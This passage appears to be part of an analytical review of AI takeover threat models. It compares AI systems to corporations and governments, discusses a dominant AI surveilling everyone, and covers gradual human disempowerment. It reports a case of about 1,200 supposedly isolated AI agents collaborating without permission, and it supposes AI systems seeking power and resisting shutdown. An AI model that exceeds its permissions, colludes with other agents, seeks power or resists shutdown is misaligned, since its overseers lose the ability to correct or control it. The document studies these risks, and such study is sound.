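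Members of a coalition have to trust one another, and AI could help them do so. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties with different values could jointly design an AI system to enforce their agreement. Governments could use such a system to unite against a misaligned AI, but AI systems with different aims could also use one to share power instead of fighting over it.

A dominant AI system could watch everyone else. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, which a rich world could afford. Finnveden and colleagues think that far less surveillance would be enough, provided the system kept others from building powerful weapons, founding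 a rival institution or leaving for space. Other AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because a watcher may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so the dominant system would have to stay more capable than the others or ban any that would surpass it.

### Corporations as a test case

Grace also tests the usual argument for AI risk by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as maximum revenue, that differ from what people want, and nobody has a reliable way to correct those goals. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they use their resources to gain more. By the same reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future from humanity, yet few people expect this. Grace accepts that there may be good reasons why they won't, such as being made up of humans or not being clever or coherent enough. But anyone making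 the argument about AI then has to include those reasons and show that they don't apply to AI systems.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against the comparison, without mentioning Grace. He argues that corporations are not superintelligent and coordinate poorly. They do much better than individuals at work they can divide among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft entering a Go match in 2010 could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies often make worse strategic choices than their cleverest employee would.

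People inside a company also have their own interests. A company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive killed, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. And every company faces others of similar size, as well as governments and a public who think as fast as it does. An AI system might think much faster, rewrite its own methods and run many copies that cooperated perfectly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked together without permission.

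Most of Yudkowsky's contrasts describe a system far beyond human ability. They answer Grace's objection for such a system, but much of it still applies to one that is only somewhat better than people at planning. Arbital also assumes that copies would cooperate perfectly, although that depends on the copies' goals.

Firms and AI systems are also no longer separate. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, the transcript of a video by Robert Miles, assumes that corporations don't use AI, because the comparison would otherwise become circular. Corporations now use AI for much of their work. This could make them better at strategy, which would strengthen people's side of any contest with AI, but it could also remove some of the employees who now keep corporations in check.

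*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the EA Forum, argues that governments are the better comparison because the most powerful of them are much stronger than any company. They also more closely resemble the AI-held power at issue here, since they have armies and can make their own laws. As an example of the enormous harm some have done, MacAskill cites Stalin's Great Terror, which killed around a million people. Yet governments fall too, often because soldiers or police refuse to defend them. An automated army would remove that danger for a human dictator as well as for an AI system.

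### Goals, capability and circumstances

An AI system differs from a company in its goals, its capabilities and its environment. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

| Cause of a firm's decline | What decides whether it affects an AI system | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to replace its own product | Whether it wants to survive or only wants its aims to survive | Goals |
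| Conflict between divisions and between managers and owners | Whether its copies want the same outcome | Goals |
| Habits that are slow to change | Whether it can learn without changing its aims | Capability |
| Succession and departing staff | Whether it can copy itself and prevent theft | Capability |
| Customers who leave | Whether it still needs users who are free to choose | Circumstances |
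| Courts and governments | Whether anyone stronger remains | Circumstances |

Computer programs do not age, and this includes harmless ones such as chess programs. Not ageing makes a system's power last only if the system seeks power and can get it. Grace doubts that many goals would make a takeover worthwhile. For example, a system told to increase Amazon's market share within the law might persuade people to buy absurd amounts of shopping but never have a reason to attack them. If Grace is right, a very capable system could be able to hold power indefinitely but never try to gain it.

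Goals can also weaken a system that does seek power. A system that cares about its own survival has a stronger reason to resist shutdown, but its copies have more reason to fight each other. A system that cares only about an outcome in the world may cooperate better with its copies and accept being replaced by a successor with the same aim, so it would probably be harder to dislodge.

People can change an AI system's circumstances most directly. They can decide whether AI systems may own property, who controls the chip factories, and whether essential services can run without AI. They can make these decisions without knowing a system's goals, but the decisions help only if people make them while they still can. If a ruling system's risk of losing power halved each period, it would fall to an eighth of its original level after three periods.

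### Many systems and no ruler

People might lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, that dependence would weaken even if each system did what its owner asked.

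Competition would drive the change, because a company that had people check every decision would lose business to a faster one that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people would be able to do them. Companies that profited from the change could spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

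People might grow richer while this happened. Suppose their total income is 60% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After thirty years they earn about 81% more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 6%. Most production would then serve someone or something else. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become hard to afford.

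Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a darker comparison, to the devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies. He regards competition policy as a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI. Competition policy could keep one company from owning everything. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition also pushes firms to replace people, so breaking up the largest AI company might not slow that process at all.

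The change would probably begin with people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems acting alone. If the assistants subtly shift such a team's values and the team still outperforms people working without AI, human values could lose influence while humans still hold the jobs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to their societies and organise against it. The mere expectation that AI will soon take over could set off a major conflict long before it does, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Such a conflict might slow AI, divide the world into countries that restrict it and countries that don't, or reverse the trend. *Liberalism Forever*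 (2026) also gives a more hopeful account of existing institutions, and proposes adapting them to the far future instead of inventing radically new ones.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect economic pressure to wear it down. Jedlička is right that they leave out much of what usually happens when large groups lose status and income. The objection shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but not that resistance would succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a country whose citizens had handed most decisions to AI could still recover if they kept the ability to run the country themselves.

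That ability would shrink with disuse, and so would their bargaining power. A general strike can stop a country where people do most of the work, but it would stop far less in one where they do a tenth of it. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when most people still had jobs and the loss of influence was hardest to see.
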